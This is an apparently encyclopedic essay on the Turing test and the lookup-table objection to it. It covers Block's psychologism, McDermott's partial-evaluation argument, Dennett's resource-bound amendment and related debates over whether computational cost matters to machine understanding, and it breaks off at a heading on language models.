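# Computational complexity and behavioural tests of machine understanding

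## The Turing test, the lookup table and the cost of computing

A behavioural test judges a system only by its outputs. The best known is the Turing test, in which a judge, conversing by text, tries to tell a machine from a person. A standard objection to it is the lookup table, which stores a reply to every possible conversation so far. Such a table would converse as sensibly as a person, yet most people deny that it would understand anything. It would also be far too large to build. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the size matters, and so about whether a test of understanding should measure the computing resources an answer requires as well as its correctness. Language models, neural networks trained to predict text, have made this a practical question, because their training text may include the questions that testers later ask them.

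### Turing's test and what a pass means

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a game for three people. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as in the original game. He offered this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. These figures are part of his forecast, and the test itself can run longer, with more judges and a stricter pass mark. In a 1952 BBC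 discussion, Turing said that success with no questions barred was at least 100 years away, according to the philosopher Diane Proudfoot in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

Turing treated passing the test as a sufficient condition for thinking but not a necessary one, so a failure showed little. He noted that a man pretending to be a computer would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and that a machine might likewise fail while doing something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". He called this a very strong objection, and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did play the game well. The philosopher Jack Copeland, introducing the paper in a 2004 edition of Turing's work, compares passing to breathing: anyone who breathes spontaneously is alive, but someone can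 be alive without doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* makes the more cautious claim that a machine's ability to hold a conversation with us gives us good grounds to suppose that it has our kind of intelligence.

Turing does not seem to have meant his proposal as a definition of thinking. The philosopher Ned Block, in a 1990 chapter, describes it as a behaviourist definition of intelligence, one that equates a mental quality with a pattern of behaviour, but Copeland finds no support for this in Turing's text. If a machine can think and still fail the game, then thinking cannot simply be success in it. Turing also told his radio audience in 1952, as IEEE Spectrum records, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking".

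### A dictionary of every reply

The lookup table entered the debate in 1956, when Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and John McCarthy, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, used it to object to a definition of thinking they credited to Turing. The objection appears in the opening pages of *Automata Studies*, a volume they edited, in a passage that Copeland quotes. In principle, someone could build a machine that stores an arbitrarily chosen reply to every input it might receive and merely looks up each reply in a "dictionary". With a suitable dictionary, the machine would satisfy Turing's definition but would not fit the usual idea of thinking. Shannon and McCarthy concluded that a definition must include how the machine arrives at its responses. Block later built a full argument on such a machine.

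The dictionary must cover the whole conversation, not just the latest remark. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, gives an example in which the judge remarks that it is sunny, the machine answers that the forecast was for rain, and the judge admits to having lied. The machine then looks up the judge's two remarks, in order, to find its next reply. It doesn't need to include its own earlier reply in the lookup, because the judge's remarks already determine what that reply was. Each stored reply also needs a set of timings, or the machine would give itself away by doing a long division as fast as a simple sum. McDermott adds that the conversation must have a fixed time limit, because otherwise a simple table would not be adequate, and that the judges must not compare notes, because the same table governs all their conversations.

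Turing compared his game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a pupil really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks the writer of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The writer says it wouldn't scan, so the examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would. With follow-up questions like these, an examiner can soon catch a pupil who has memorized a few answers, but not a table that holds a reply to every follow-up.

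### Time, memory and program length

The table takes few steps to produce an answer but is enormously long to write down, so it helps to measure these resources separately. The terms come from computational complexity theory, which studies the resources needed to solve problems. Time is the number of elementary steps a system takes to produce an answer. Memory is the storage it needs while it works. Program length is the number of bits needed to write the system down, including any data that comes with it. A limit on any of these is a resource bound.

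A system can need little of one resource and a great deal of another, as when a short program takes an enormous time to run. In the 1952 discussion, which Copeland quotes, the mathematician Max Newman said that it would take only an hour or two to write a routine that made the Manchester computer analyse every possible game of chess. Running it would take thousands of millions of years. Turing replied that "this time factor" was the one question that would involve all the real technical difficulty.

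A lookup table, by contrast, is quick to consult but enormous to write down and store. Newman's figure of thousands of millions of years, which Proudfoot cites as an answer to the lookup-table objection, applies to a program that works the moves out, and a well-ordered table requires no such search. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, correctly identifies the problem as the size of the machine, not the time it spends searching.

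Storage can often substitute for computing time. Someone who had completed Newman's chess analysis could record the best move for every position, and a machine could then answer at once. Precomputation is work done before anyone asks a question, such as filling a table or training a neural network. A machine's response time does not include this work.

Turing had in mind a machine far smaller than a complete lookup table. He expected about 10^9 binary digits of storage to be enough, half of what he gave as the capacity of the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He estimated that some sixty people, each working at his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, could write the program in fifty years if they threw nothing away.

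### Polynomial and exponential growth

With an alphabet of 27 symbols, the letters and a space, the lookup table would need replies to 27 possible questions of one character, 729 of two characters, and 27^100, or about 10^143, of 100 characters. Yet a machine can read a 100-character question in 100 steps and find the stored reply in about as many. It follows one of 27 branches for each character, and the hundredth branch ends at the reply. Each additional character makes the table 27 times larger but adds only one step to the reading.

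| Characters in the question (n) | Steps to read it (n) | n squared | Possible questions (27^n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 19,683 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | about 2 × 10^14 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | about 4 × 10^71 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | about 10^143 |

Growth like n or n squared is polynomial, and growth like 2^n or 27^n is exponential. Theorists generally call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) illustrates the gap with arithmetic. The method taught in schools multiplies two n-digit numbers in about n squared steps. The fastest method known when he wrote for the reverse task, finding the prime factors of an n-digit number, took about 2 to the power of the cube root of n steps, and much of the cryptography on the internet relies on that difference. He also compares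 reading a 400-page book with reading every possible book of that length. He admits that the rule has exceptions, since a method that takes 1.00000001^n steps would in practice be much faster than one that takes n^10000. But theorists have found that polynomial methods usually are the practical ones, and the line between polynomial and exponential stays the same under almost any change in the details of the machine.

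Both terms describe how the resources needed grow, not how large they are at any one point. A table for questions of three characters fits on a phone. Showing that a table is impossible requires a specific length and a specific limit on storage. Shieber puts the information capacity of the universe at about 10^120 bits, and a table with 10^143 entries far exceeds that. Most of those entries would be answers to gibberish, though a judge is free to type gibberish. If the table covered only plausible English, it would need roughly 2^100, or 10^30, entries for questions of 100 characters, based on Shannon's estimate that English carries about one bit of information per character. That number is far smaller, but it still doubles with each added character, and the table has to cover whole conversations. Ten such questions bring the count to 2^1000, or about 10^301.

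### Understanding, intelligence and consciousness

People on both sides of the argument switch between "understanding", "intelligence" and "consciousness", which mean different things. Understanding is always of something, such as a sentence, a proof or a subject. Someone who understands a sentence can say what follows from it, rephrase it and notice when it is out of place. Intelligence is more general. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) uses the word to mean something like having thought or reason, not the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. Consciousness is felt experience. It is not enough for understanding, since a listener can be wide awake and not understand a word of Hungarian. Whether understanding requires consciousness is disputed.

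Turing wrote mostly about thinking and brought in understanding through the oral examination. He granted that there is a mystery about consciousness but did not believe that anyone had to solve it before answering his question. Block's, Shieber's and McDermott's arguments concern intelligence. McDermott assumes only that a computational model may one day account for the mind's "nonphenomenological properties", meaning everything apart from felt experience. Aaronson lists consciousness, intentionality (the capacity of thoughts to be about things) and personhood together, but discusses the lookup table mainly in terms of sentience. A proof that a program reasons would not show that it feels anything, so each conclusion should be applied only to the property its author named.

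### A definition and the evidence for it

What understanding is and what counts as good evidence of it are separate questions. Block objects to defining intelligence as passing the Turing test because this would make the test infallible, and nobody could then sensibly ask whether a machine that had passed was really intelligent. According to Shieber, people who reject the test think of intelligence as being like a bad cold, whose symptoms a schoolboy can fake because the cause is hidden. People who accept the test think of it as being like fluency in Italian, which anyone who can converse perfectly for an hour really has.

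A lookup table only has to be conceivable to refute a definition, but it undermines a piece of evidence only if a tester might actually meet one. Copeland relies on this difference in his reply to Shannon and McCarthy. He argues that their table shows "whatever passes, thinks" to be false in some possible world, where a computer can store and search something so large, while Turing needed the principle to be true only in the actual world. McDermott agrees that Turing was not offering a definition, but says he does not see what difference the possible worlds make. They make little difference to anyone who wants to know what understanding is, because if an impossible table would lack understanding, that is still a clue to what understanding requires. Copeland's reply is strong for a tester, but it covers only the complete table. The answers to a fixed examination of a thousand questions fit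 in a small file, and a language model could have absorbed them through contamination, the presence of test material in its training data.

The main positions differ over how the table's size bears on these two questions. Block holds that whether a reply is intelligent depends on the processing behind it, and he denies that a limit on resources is the missing condition. McDermott replies that the table could be an optimized version of an intelligent program, in which case nobody can dismiss its intelligence out of hand. Shieber grants Block the logical point but argues that, because no machine can store more than the universe holds, even a short test can rule out memorization with a very small chance of error. Critics of John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a program that converses without understanding, hold that a compact and efficient program would need concepts and the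 ability to reason. Aaronson finds that view extremely interesting but does not endorse it. He claims only that anyone who says a machine cannot pass must make an argument about resources. According to McDermott, David Dowe and Alan Hájek would also require compression, so that a program must pass the test and be of reasonable size. Others use generalization as the measure, meaning correct performance on inputs that were not available when the system was built or trained. Some of them also count how much training the system needed.

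## Block's case that processing matters and table size does not

Shannon and McCarthy gave the lookup table a few lines. Twenty-five years later, Block used it to argue for psychologism, his name for the thesis that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the character of the internal information processing that produces it. In his view, two systems could match in all their actual and potential behaviour, so that no behavioural test could tell them apart. One could still be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all, because of how each gets from question to answer.

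Block's psychologism excludes at least one kind of processing but leaves open how many other kinds could count as intelligent, so it doesn't require a mind to work like a human brain. The philosopher Michael Dummett had written that if a Martian or a robot behaved as a speaker of a language must, it would deserve as much credit for knowing the language as a human does, whatever its mechanism. Block agrees about the Martians. He imagines humans trading with them, writing for their journals and enjoying their films, and then discovering that Martian minds work on different principles, as if two engineers had solved the same design problem in different ways. He thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call the Martians unintelligent for that reason.

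### From passing a test to having a capacity

Block strengthens the behaviourist definition of intelligence before attacking it. He first replaces the crude version, passing the Turing test, with a disposition to pass it, so that one lucky pass or unlucky failure doesn't settle whether a machine is intelligent. But the definition still depends on a judge, who can be wrong. A sharp judge might fail an intelligent machine because its style is machine-like. A gullible one might be fooled by ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program of about 200 lines, which imitates a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father" and returning stock questions about them. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore removes the judge and supposes, for the sake of argument, that behaviourists can define a "sensible" reply without relying on the notion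 of intelligence. He doubts that they can, and calls the assumption an enormous concession.

The repaired version also has to survive the usual objections to behaviourism. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach pointed out that what a desire makes someone do depends on their other mental states. For example, a person who wants an ice cream won't take the one in front of her if she thinks it is axle grease. Hilary Putnam imagined people who feel pain and never show it. Block observes that such cases show that intelligent behaviour isn't necessary for intelligence, since a clever being might hide its cleverness or be paralysed, but leave open whether it is sufficient. Someone can fake pain without feeling any, but faking intelligence perfectly would seem to require intelligence.

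To deal with hiding and paralysis, Block replaces the disposition with a capacity. A disposition is roughly a list of conditionals, each pairing an input with an output. A capacity adds internal conditions to each pairing, such as working muscles and a wish to cooperate. A paralysed philosopher has no disposition to answer questions but still has the capacity.

Block calls the result the neo-Turing Test conception of intelligence. It equates intelligence, or at least the conversational kind, with the capacity to give sensible replies to a series of remarks, "whatever they may be". The last four words require a system to be ready for everything the interrogator might have said as well as what she did say, and a complete lookup table meets this requirement.

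### The string-searcher and the tree-searcher

Block describes how to build a machine that converses by looking up stored replies. People could type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour, because they could type only finitely many strings of letters in that time. A large and clever team goes through all the strings of sentences and keeps those that read as conversations in which at least the second speaker makes sense. The machine stores these on tape. When the interrogator types sentence A, it finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When she then types C, it finds the strings that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. Block suggests that the team might find the work easier if they imitated a specific person, such as his Aunt Bertha.

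In a variant, the programmers write one reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to each thing the interrogator might say next, and so on to the end of the hour. The conversations form a tree, and each conversation is a path down it. This tree-searcher needs much less tape, because conversations with the same beginning share a branch. The programmers don't have to foresee clever questions in either version, because they write a reply to every sequence of letters and spaces. Someone posting in an online discussion as NedBlock (2010) explained this to a reader who wondered how the programmers could anticipate every theory a judge might describe, pointing out that some of the sequences happen to describe those theories.

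The construction also extends beyond typed conversation. Block imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Nobody would call them unintelligent for that, yet they can receive only finitely many different sequences of pictures in a given time. The same is true of any creature whose senses have limited resolution. In principle, programmers could list a response to every possible course of experience and put the list in a robot, and the robot would act in every situation as intelligently as a person.

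### "The intelligence of a toaster"

The machine satisfies the neo-Turing Test conception, but Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". The intelligence it appears to have belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun as a reply to exactly that conversation. Block says that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence even though people designed it, just as children have their own however much their parents did to produce it.

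Block compares the table to a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies when an intelligent person is at the other end, though nobody credits the radio with intelligence. He also uses the comparison to show a difference. The radio has to carry each question to the person who answers it, whereas the table's programmers finish their work before the test begins and never hear the questions. The table therefore has the capacity to respond, which the radio lacks, so only the table is a counterexample to the neo-Turing Test conception.

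In Block's chess example, a man called Jones plays two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. Jones copies the first grandmaster's opening move onto the second board, waits for the answer, carries it back to the first board, and continues in this way. He plays brilliantly on both boards, using a method he found in a comic book. Block uses the example to answer the charge that he has invented a new meaning for "intelligent". People already accept that a performance can mislead when it merely echoes someone else's intelligence. Jones, though, resembles the radio more than the table, because he cannot make a move without a live grandmaster. Shieber compares him to an impostor who proves a false identity by passing each challenge to the real owner and relaying the answers. Cutting off contact with the helper would expose Jones or the impostor, but not the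 table, which answers without outside help.

Block blames the machine's lack of intelligence on how it processes information, not on its echoing of its programmers. In a footnote, he supposes that the same machine came together by cosmic accident, so that there were no programmers to echo. He says it would be just as unintelligent, because its information processing would still be "of the most elementary sort". He thinks it lacks a kind of richness, which may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving. He admits that he cannot say much more about this richness, but argues that he doesn't have to, because anyone can reject a definition of life that implies paper clips are alive without having a better definition to offer.

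That is logically fair, but it depends heavily on the reader agreeing that looking things up isn't thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this is not obvious, because the machine does process information, if not very efficiently, and that processing together with its behaviour might be enough for some level of intelligence. McDermott's suggestion that a table could be an intelligent program in optimized form challenges the same assumption. Block's best response is the cosmic accident, which removes both the programmers and the precomputation, leaving only a search for a matching entry.

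### Ben-Yami's reply

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine is unintelligent, but he argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) that the fault lies in its linguistic behaviour rather than its processing. He concludes that the example supports a version of behaviourism. In an interview with Richard Marshall, he explained that we know the machine lacks intelligence because it can only reproduce answers that someone gave it in advance. If the programmers had supplied foolish answers, it would have answered foolishly. We can see this without knowing anything about tapes or trees. He says the machine fools the examiner because there is something about its linguistic capacities that she doesn't know.

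Ben-Yami is right that the details of the mechanism are irrelevant. But having its answers in advance is not something the machine does in response to a question. Block defines behaviour as what a system does and what it would have done given different stimuli. What the machine would have done with other tapes inside it looks like a fact about its construction. Ben-Yami could reply that loading the tapes is a form of teaching, and so a stimulus, to which the machine and a person respond differently, since a person would sometimes object to being taught nonsense and the machine never would. This reply works for a machine that someone can still load, but not for one that nobody can alter, or for one produced by accident, which would converse in the same way although nobody had loaded its tapes.

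Part of the disagreement is over the word "behaviour". Ben-Yami told Marshall that the criteria for what someone thinks include anything that can show itself publicly, of which behaviour is only a part. The origin of the machine's answers could count as public in that sense, but it doesn't appear in the conversation. An examiner who sees only the outputs is therefore no better able to judge the machine on Ben-Yami's account than on Block's.

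### Too many conversations to store

The sixth objection Block considers is that no one could build the machine. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Block assumes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them mean something, and that an hour's test takes 100 sentences. That gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible strings of sentences, which is more than the number of particles in the universe.

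Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible. Behaviourists offered their accounts as analyses of concepts, and a coherent description of a counterexample is enough to refute an analysis. He repeated the point in a later chapter, *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*. If intelligence simply meant the ability to pass the test, an unintelligent machine that passed would be as impossible as a married bachelor, even in a universe with very different physics.

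This answer succeeds against a definition of intelligence. A defender of the test might instead appeal to a law of nature, and say that in our universe anything able to converse sensibly about everything is in fact intelligent. Block replies that the laws preventing the machine from being built are physical laws about how finely matter divides and how fast signals travel, which could be different in a world where human psychology was the same. He adds a better argument in a footnote. If sensible conversation and intelligence always go together, something presumably explains why. Perhaps only creatures with a certain cognitive structure can converse like that. But then intelligence is the structure, and the conversation is a sign of it. This is a good reason not to define intelligence by conversation, but it doesn't undermine the use of conversation as evidence. The whole argument is compatible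 with Copeland's defence of Turing, which needs the test to be reliable only in the actual world.

In 1981 Block also tried to show that the machine might be physically possible. If matter were infinitely divisible somewhere, the tapes could fit into a space the size of a human head. Shieber later answered that physics limits storage however finely matter divides. Block's more practical suggestions were to restrict the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, and to use the tree-searcher. These would save space, but not nearly enough. If the interrogator types 50 of the 100 sentences, a tree with one reply for each of her possible remarks needs about 10^750 entries instead of 10^1500 strings. To fit within Shieber's limit of 10^120 bits for the whole universe, the tree could allow her only about 250 possible sentences at each turn instead of 10^15, and even Basic English has 722,500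 two-word sequences.

Block also suggests that a machine might do as well as most people in an actual test with a fairly small number of trees and a bag of tricks like ELIZA's, because people misread questions, get bored and ramble, and some would spend the hour complaining about the test. Perhaps it could, but a machine that rambles to cover the gaps in its trees lacks the capacity to reply sensibly whatever anyone says. Its success would show that the test was lax, but it would not be a counterexample to the neo-Turing Test conception. Block later stopped arguing that the full machine could exist. The chapter with Aunt Bubbles says that the number of strings is "too vast to exist", and the comment by NedBlock says that the machine is of course impossible but that this doesn't matter, because the point is conceptual.

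### Tests with no fixed length

The seventh objection is that the table covers only an hour of conversation, while a proper test would not announce its length beforehand. Block replies that people have a time limit too, since few could pass a Turing test that lasted ninety years and nobody could pass one that lasted five hundred.

His critic then appeals to an idealization used by linguists such as Noam Chomsky, who say that people have the capacity to understand sentences of any length and are held back only by distraction, limited memory, death and similar limits. Without these limits, a person could presumably converse forever, and the table could not. Block concedes this, but replies that the critic has had to distinguish the mechanisms of language from those of memory and motivation, and that a behaviourist may not appeal to such mechanisms. He adds that if the critic removes only death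 from natural causes, people might eventually fill their memories. If those memories held two hundred years of conversation, a table whose conversations looped back to the beginning after a thousand years might do as well as a person, and only a being with a far larger memory would find it repetitive.

The retort works against behaviourists, but the concession is what matters for the question of size. On the idealized picture, a person's way of producing replies need not change as the test gets longer, but the table's builders have to add entries, and each further remark multiplies the number they need. One can state this difference without mentioning memory or motivation, by measuring how the machine's size grows with the length of the test.

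### Dennett's amendment

The eighth objection makes that difference a condition of intelligence. Block credits it to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who raised it when responding to Block at a conference in 1978 and told him that he held the resulting view. It starts from a remark by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, that the task of intelligence is to avert the ever-present threat of an "exponential explosion of search". Under the amended definition, intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly while averting such an explosion. The table's problem is its size, not its search time, so Shieber restates the condition as a limit on storage, which makes it more plausible.

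Block first responds that the amendment concedes his point. It places a condition, though a minimal one, on what happens inside the system, so anyone who accepts it has accepted psychologism. He is right, and a behaviourist therefore cannot accept the amendment and remain a behaviourist. But someone who is not committed to behaviourism can agree that processing matters and still propose that staying within a resource bound is the feature of processing that counts. Block needs his other arguments to reject that proposal.

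Block raises a dilemma about the word "averts". If a system can avert the explosion just by postponing it for long enough, the table or some variant of it may qualify, since it might last through a test of reasonable length. If the system has to avoid explosive methods altogether, people may not qualify, because human thought may itself rely on methods that need exponentially more resources as problems get longer and succeed only because everyday problems are short.

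The claim about postponing depends on the machine's being feasible, which Block later gave up. His own figures show how little time it would gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Frank Tipler's estimate that a human brain can code as much as 10^15 bits. Block estimates that an interrogator can open with any of 10^15 meaningful sentences, so a table with the storage of a brain would be full before it held a reply to each one. Even a trillion times as much storage would not cover every possible second remark. A fixed storage limit anywhere in that range would admit people and exclude the table, without anyone having to decide whether the processes underlying human thought are exponential. But any particular limit looks arbitrary and could unfairly exclude intelligent aliens with much larger brains.

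Shieber treats avoiding explosive methods as sufficient for intelligence, not as part of its definition, so people who failed to avoid them could still be intelligent. Block answered this sort of move in his discussion of long tests, where he said that a sufficient condition humans don't satisfy would be of little interest. But there is little reason to think that humans fail a condition on storage, since the same brain manages a one-minute conversation and an hour-long one. The dilemma therefore loses much of its force when the condition concerns memory instead of search.

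Block's remaining objection is that the amendment is ad hoc, because it excludes one awkward case and another may turn up that needs its own exclusion. Shieber replies that the amendment rests on a principle. People object to the table because it has memorized its answers, and a ban on exponential storage rules out exactly that. This explains why someone would adopt the condition, but it doesn't show that the condition excludes every case it should, and Block had other cases to raise.

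### Simulating a person particle by particle

In the most striking of Block's examples, a computer holds the position, velocity and charge of every particle in your body at one moment. From these, and from the energy that reaches your senses, it calculates how the particles will move. Block assumes Newtonian mechanics for convenience. In a Turing test, the relevant calculation is how light from the screen leads to the movement of your typing fingers. The computer could control a robot that behaved as you would in any situation. When you would be doing philosophy, the robot would produce your philosophical remarks, but in Block's opinion it would be calculating the paths of particles to mimic someone doing philosophy, rather than doing philosophy itself.

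Dennett's amendment doesn't exclude this machine, because it starts from a description whose size depends on your body and not on the length of the conversation. To continue for another minute, it solves the same equations again, which Block says causes no explosion for many kinds of equation. If it can simulate an hour, it may be able to simulate a decade. It has stored no replies either, so Shieber's objection to memorization doesn't apply. Block allows that the machine may be physically impossible, because the interactions may be too complex for any computer. In that case, a fixed limit on size or speed might exclude it, although a limit on growth would not. He therefore adds two machines that are closer to feasible, one that calculates the changes of state of your neurons and one that works from a complete theory of your psychology.

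The hard part is showing that any of these machines is unintelligent. Block says only that they "arguably" are, and gives part of an argument for the last one. He replaces the computer in the robot's head with a very small, intelligent person who speaks only Chinese and has a manual, in Chinese, describing your psychological mechanisms. When someone asks the robot who its favourite philosopher is, the person receives a description of the sounds, works out from the manual that you would make the noise "Heraclitus", and has the robot make it. The person understands neither the question nor the answer. Block asks why we should suppose that the robot has any thoughts when a computer does the same work.

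The toaster argument doesn't help Block here, because he faulted the table for its elementary processing, and the processing in these machines is far from elementary. He takes this to suggest that unintelligent systems that pass the test may have no interesting kind of processing in common. It could equally suggest that the simulators are intelligent. He also concedes, in a footnote, that intuitions about little men are easy to manipulate, and that some systems run by little men would be intelligent. He says the psychological simulator is not one of them, because the causal relations among its states don't mirror the relations among yours. It is far from clear that the same is true of the neuron simulator, in which the number for each neuron presumably changes in response to the numbers for its neighbours.

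Shieber finds the claim hard to distinguish in spirit from Searle's Chinese room argument, which Block rejects. In a footnote, he reports that Block told him in 2002 that it "goes too far", although its hedges might keep it literally true. Shieber quotes the passage about the robot that runs on a psychological theory, and he doesn't say whether Block would also withdraw the particle simulator. But that passage contains the only argument Block gives for calling any of the three machines unintelligent. Without it, the charge that Dennett's amendment is ad hoc lacks a convincing example. Anyone who still thinks that the particle simulator only mimics thought needs an objection other than exponential growth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for that view, since it says that the laws of physics may permit other ways of merely simulating intelligence even if they rule out the lookup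 table.

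## Whether a table shares the understanding of the program it copies

Block counts on his readers to agree that looking up replies isn't thinking. McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, thinks they agree too quickly because they picture the simple lookup mechanism and ignore the table. He argues that a mechanical procedure could turn an intelligent program into such a table. Anyone who accepts that the program thinks would then need a reason to deny that the table does.

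### McDermott's ground rules

The first rule is that the table must be exhaustive. Suppose the judge says, "My name is Pradeep. Remember that." The table needs a separate set of branches for every name the judge might give. McDermott forbids storing the name in a labelled slot and using the same branches for all names, and he also forbids Block's idea of a few trees and a bag of tricks. Anyone who added enough such devices to shrink the table to a practical size would be doing ordinary AI research, and the result might well be intelligent.

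McDermott's size estimate shows how much the tricks would have to save. If the judge may type any 500 characters, there are about 7.3 × 10^988 possible remarks. Most are gibberish, so he limits the judge to 85 words, nearly all from a list of 10,000 common ones, with a small allowance for invented words and punctuation. That leaves roughly 10^367 possible remarks per turn. By comparison, the observable universe has a volume of about 2 × 10^185 cubic Planck lengths, and a Planck length is far smaller than any particle. McDermott puts the total for 50 exchanges at about 10^17,500 nodes. His figures multiply to 10^18,350, but the error doesn't affect the argument.

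The second rule bars a table that sentient beings made by acting out every conversation. McDermott argues for it in steps. If an actor typed Aunt Bertha's replies from another room, everyone would call it cheating. It would still be cheating if 10^367 actors each recorded a reply to one remark the judge might make next, and a machine played back the one that fit. 10^734 actors could stay two remarks ahead, and about 10^17,500 could finish before the test began. McDermott sees no credible point at which a longer delay between recording and playback would make the machine legitimate.

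Block could answer that his programmers never hear the judge's remarks, so they resemble only the actors who finish in advance. But like McDermott, he credits the programmers with the table's replies, so the two disagree less here than they seem to.

The third rule leaves open the possibility that a computer program could accurately model a person's mind, except for felt experience. McDermott doesn't claim that anyone has such a program. He argues that people who rule it out already believe no program could be intelligent, so they don't need a special argument about tables. Block can accept this rule because he allows that a designed machine could be intelligent.

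### Unrolling a program

McDermott's procedure is called partial evaluation, which means doing some of a program's work in advance when some of its inputs are known. A toy program shows how this replaces computing with storage. It receives two digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and prints the total so far after each one.

```
total = 0
repeat 2 times:
    read digit
    total = total + digit
    print total
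```

The first step is to write out the body of the loop twice, so that nothing repeats. The second is to replace "read digit" with three branches, one for each possible digit. Within a branch the digit is known, so the procedure can do the addition immediately and keep only the answer. Doing the same for the second digit gives nine more answers. The program is now a table and no longer needs the variable or the plus sign.

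| First digit | First reply | Reply if the second digit is 0 | Reply if it is 1 | Reply if it is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The table holds 12 replies. Handling ten digits requires changing only the number in the second line of the original program, but the table would need 88,572 replies. For fifty digits, the table would need about 10^24 replies.

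McDermott applies the same steps to a hypothetical program that models Aunt Bertha. The program reads a remark, works out a reply from its stored knowledge, updates that knowledge and starts again. He also tracks the time remaining, which shrinks with every exchange, so the procedure must finish. He draws any random numbers in advance. The procedure then creates a branch for each possible remark. Within each branch the remark and the stored knowledge are fixed, so the procedure can work out the reply and store it. At the start, the program might have a single record that Aunt Bertha's husband is called Herb. By the end, the answer "Herb" appears in a huge number of branches, and the record is gone. McDermott proves that the result matches Block's table.

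The procedure requires no insight. Compilers, which prepare code to run on a machine, make similar changes to speed up the code. McDermott finds no plausible point in the series at which the program stops being intelligent, given that its abilities within the hour never change. He concludes that anyone who accepts that the original program has mental states cannot dismiss, without argument, the idea that the table has them too.

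### Survival, precomputation or loss

McDermott answers that the program's mental states survive, in a bizarre form and with a short lifespan. But his proof shows only that the outputs survive. To reach his conclusion, he must assume that any change that preserves a program's outputs also preserves its thinking, which Block rejects in his psychologism. The lack of a sharp boundary doesn't justify this assumption, just as it doesn't show that the last grain of a heap of sand is still a heap.

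The toy program suggests what might be lost when a table copies a program. The program answers 3 to "1, 2" and to "2, 1" for the same reason, whereas the table has two separate entries that happen to agree. Changing the program's plus sign to a minus would make ten of its twelve replies wrong, but changing one entry in the table would affect only one reply. Similarly, the Aunt Bertha program uses a single record of Herb's name to answer every question about it. If understanding a fact includes being able to use it in many connections, the table lacks part of what understanding requires, even though it gives the same replies.

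The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson make a related complaint, which McDermott quotes, that the table's early states play the wrong kind of role in causing its later ones. They compare the table to a person who can find square roots only by looking them up. McDermott replies that this comparison puts a person in the place of the lookup mechanism, when the whole table is what matters. He adds that any computer running for an hour has a finite number of possible histories, which one could draw as a tree just like Block's.

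McDermott is right that the tree alone doesn't reveal how a machine gets from one node to the next. A label for any one of 10^17,500 nodes would take up only a few kilobytes. The circuits that work out which node comes next can be far larger, and if the transitions follow no pattern, the number of components grows exponentially with the length of the label. This point helps McDermott's critics as much as him, because the same tree could describe both a machine that follows a compact set of rules and one that stores every transition separately, which are the two cases Block wants to distinguish.

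Another possibility is that the understanding belongs to the precomputation. To fill in a branch, the procedure has to work out what the Aunt Bertha program would say there, which amounts to running the program on that conversation. So if the program has mental states, it has had them in every possible conversation before the test begins. McDermott calls the transformations "perfectly mindless", but he assumes that the program they execute is not mindless. The procedure therefore comes close to breaking his second rule, since the table records a mind's replies much as it would record the actors'. He could answer that the actors only pretend to be Aunt Bertha, while the program really has the mental states. But those states occurred while the table was being filled, and the proof doesn't show that they occur again when a judge consults the table.

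The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *GAZP vs. GLUT*, also traces the mind to the table's origin, although he writes about consciousness and not understanding. GLUT stands for "giant lookup table". Almost every table of that size would produce nonsense, so he asks how one that talks like a person came to exist. If someone computed it from a specification of a human brain, the consciousness was in that computation, and the table is like a cellphone that passes on someone else's speech. If someone picked it from an enormous number of random tables because it talked sensibly, the process that picked it was probably conscious. If it arose by chance, Yudkowsky thinks it wouldn't be conscious.

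A tester can infer from the table's origin that there was probably a mind somewhere behind the conversation, but not whether the table itself has one. A table compiled from a mind would work in exactly the same way as an accidental duplicate. Yudkowsky consistently finds no consciousness in either. McDermott would give any table that passes the benefit of the doubt, but only because it might be an optimized mind. The most natural reading of the compiled table is that the understanding took place during the precomputation and the lookup adds none.

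### From the table up to the language model

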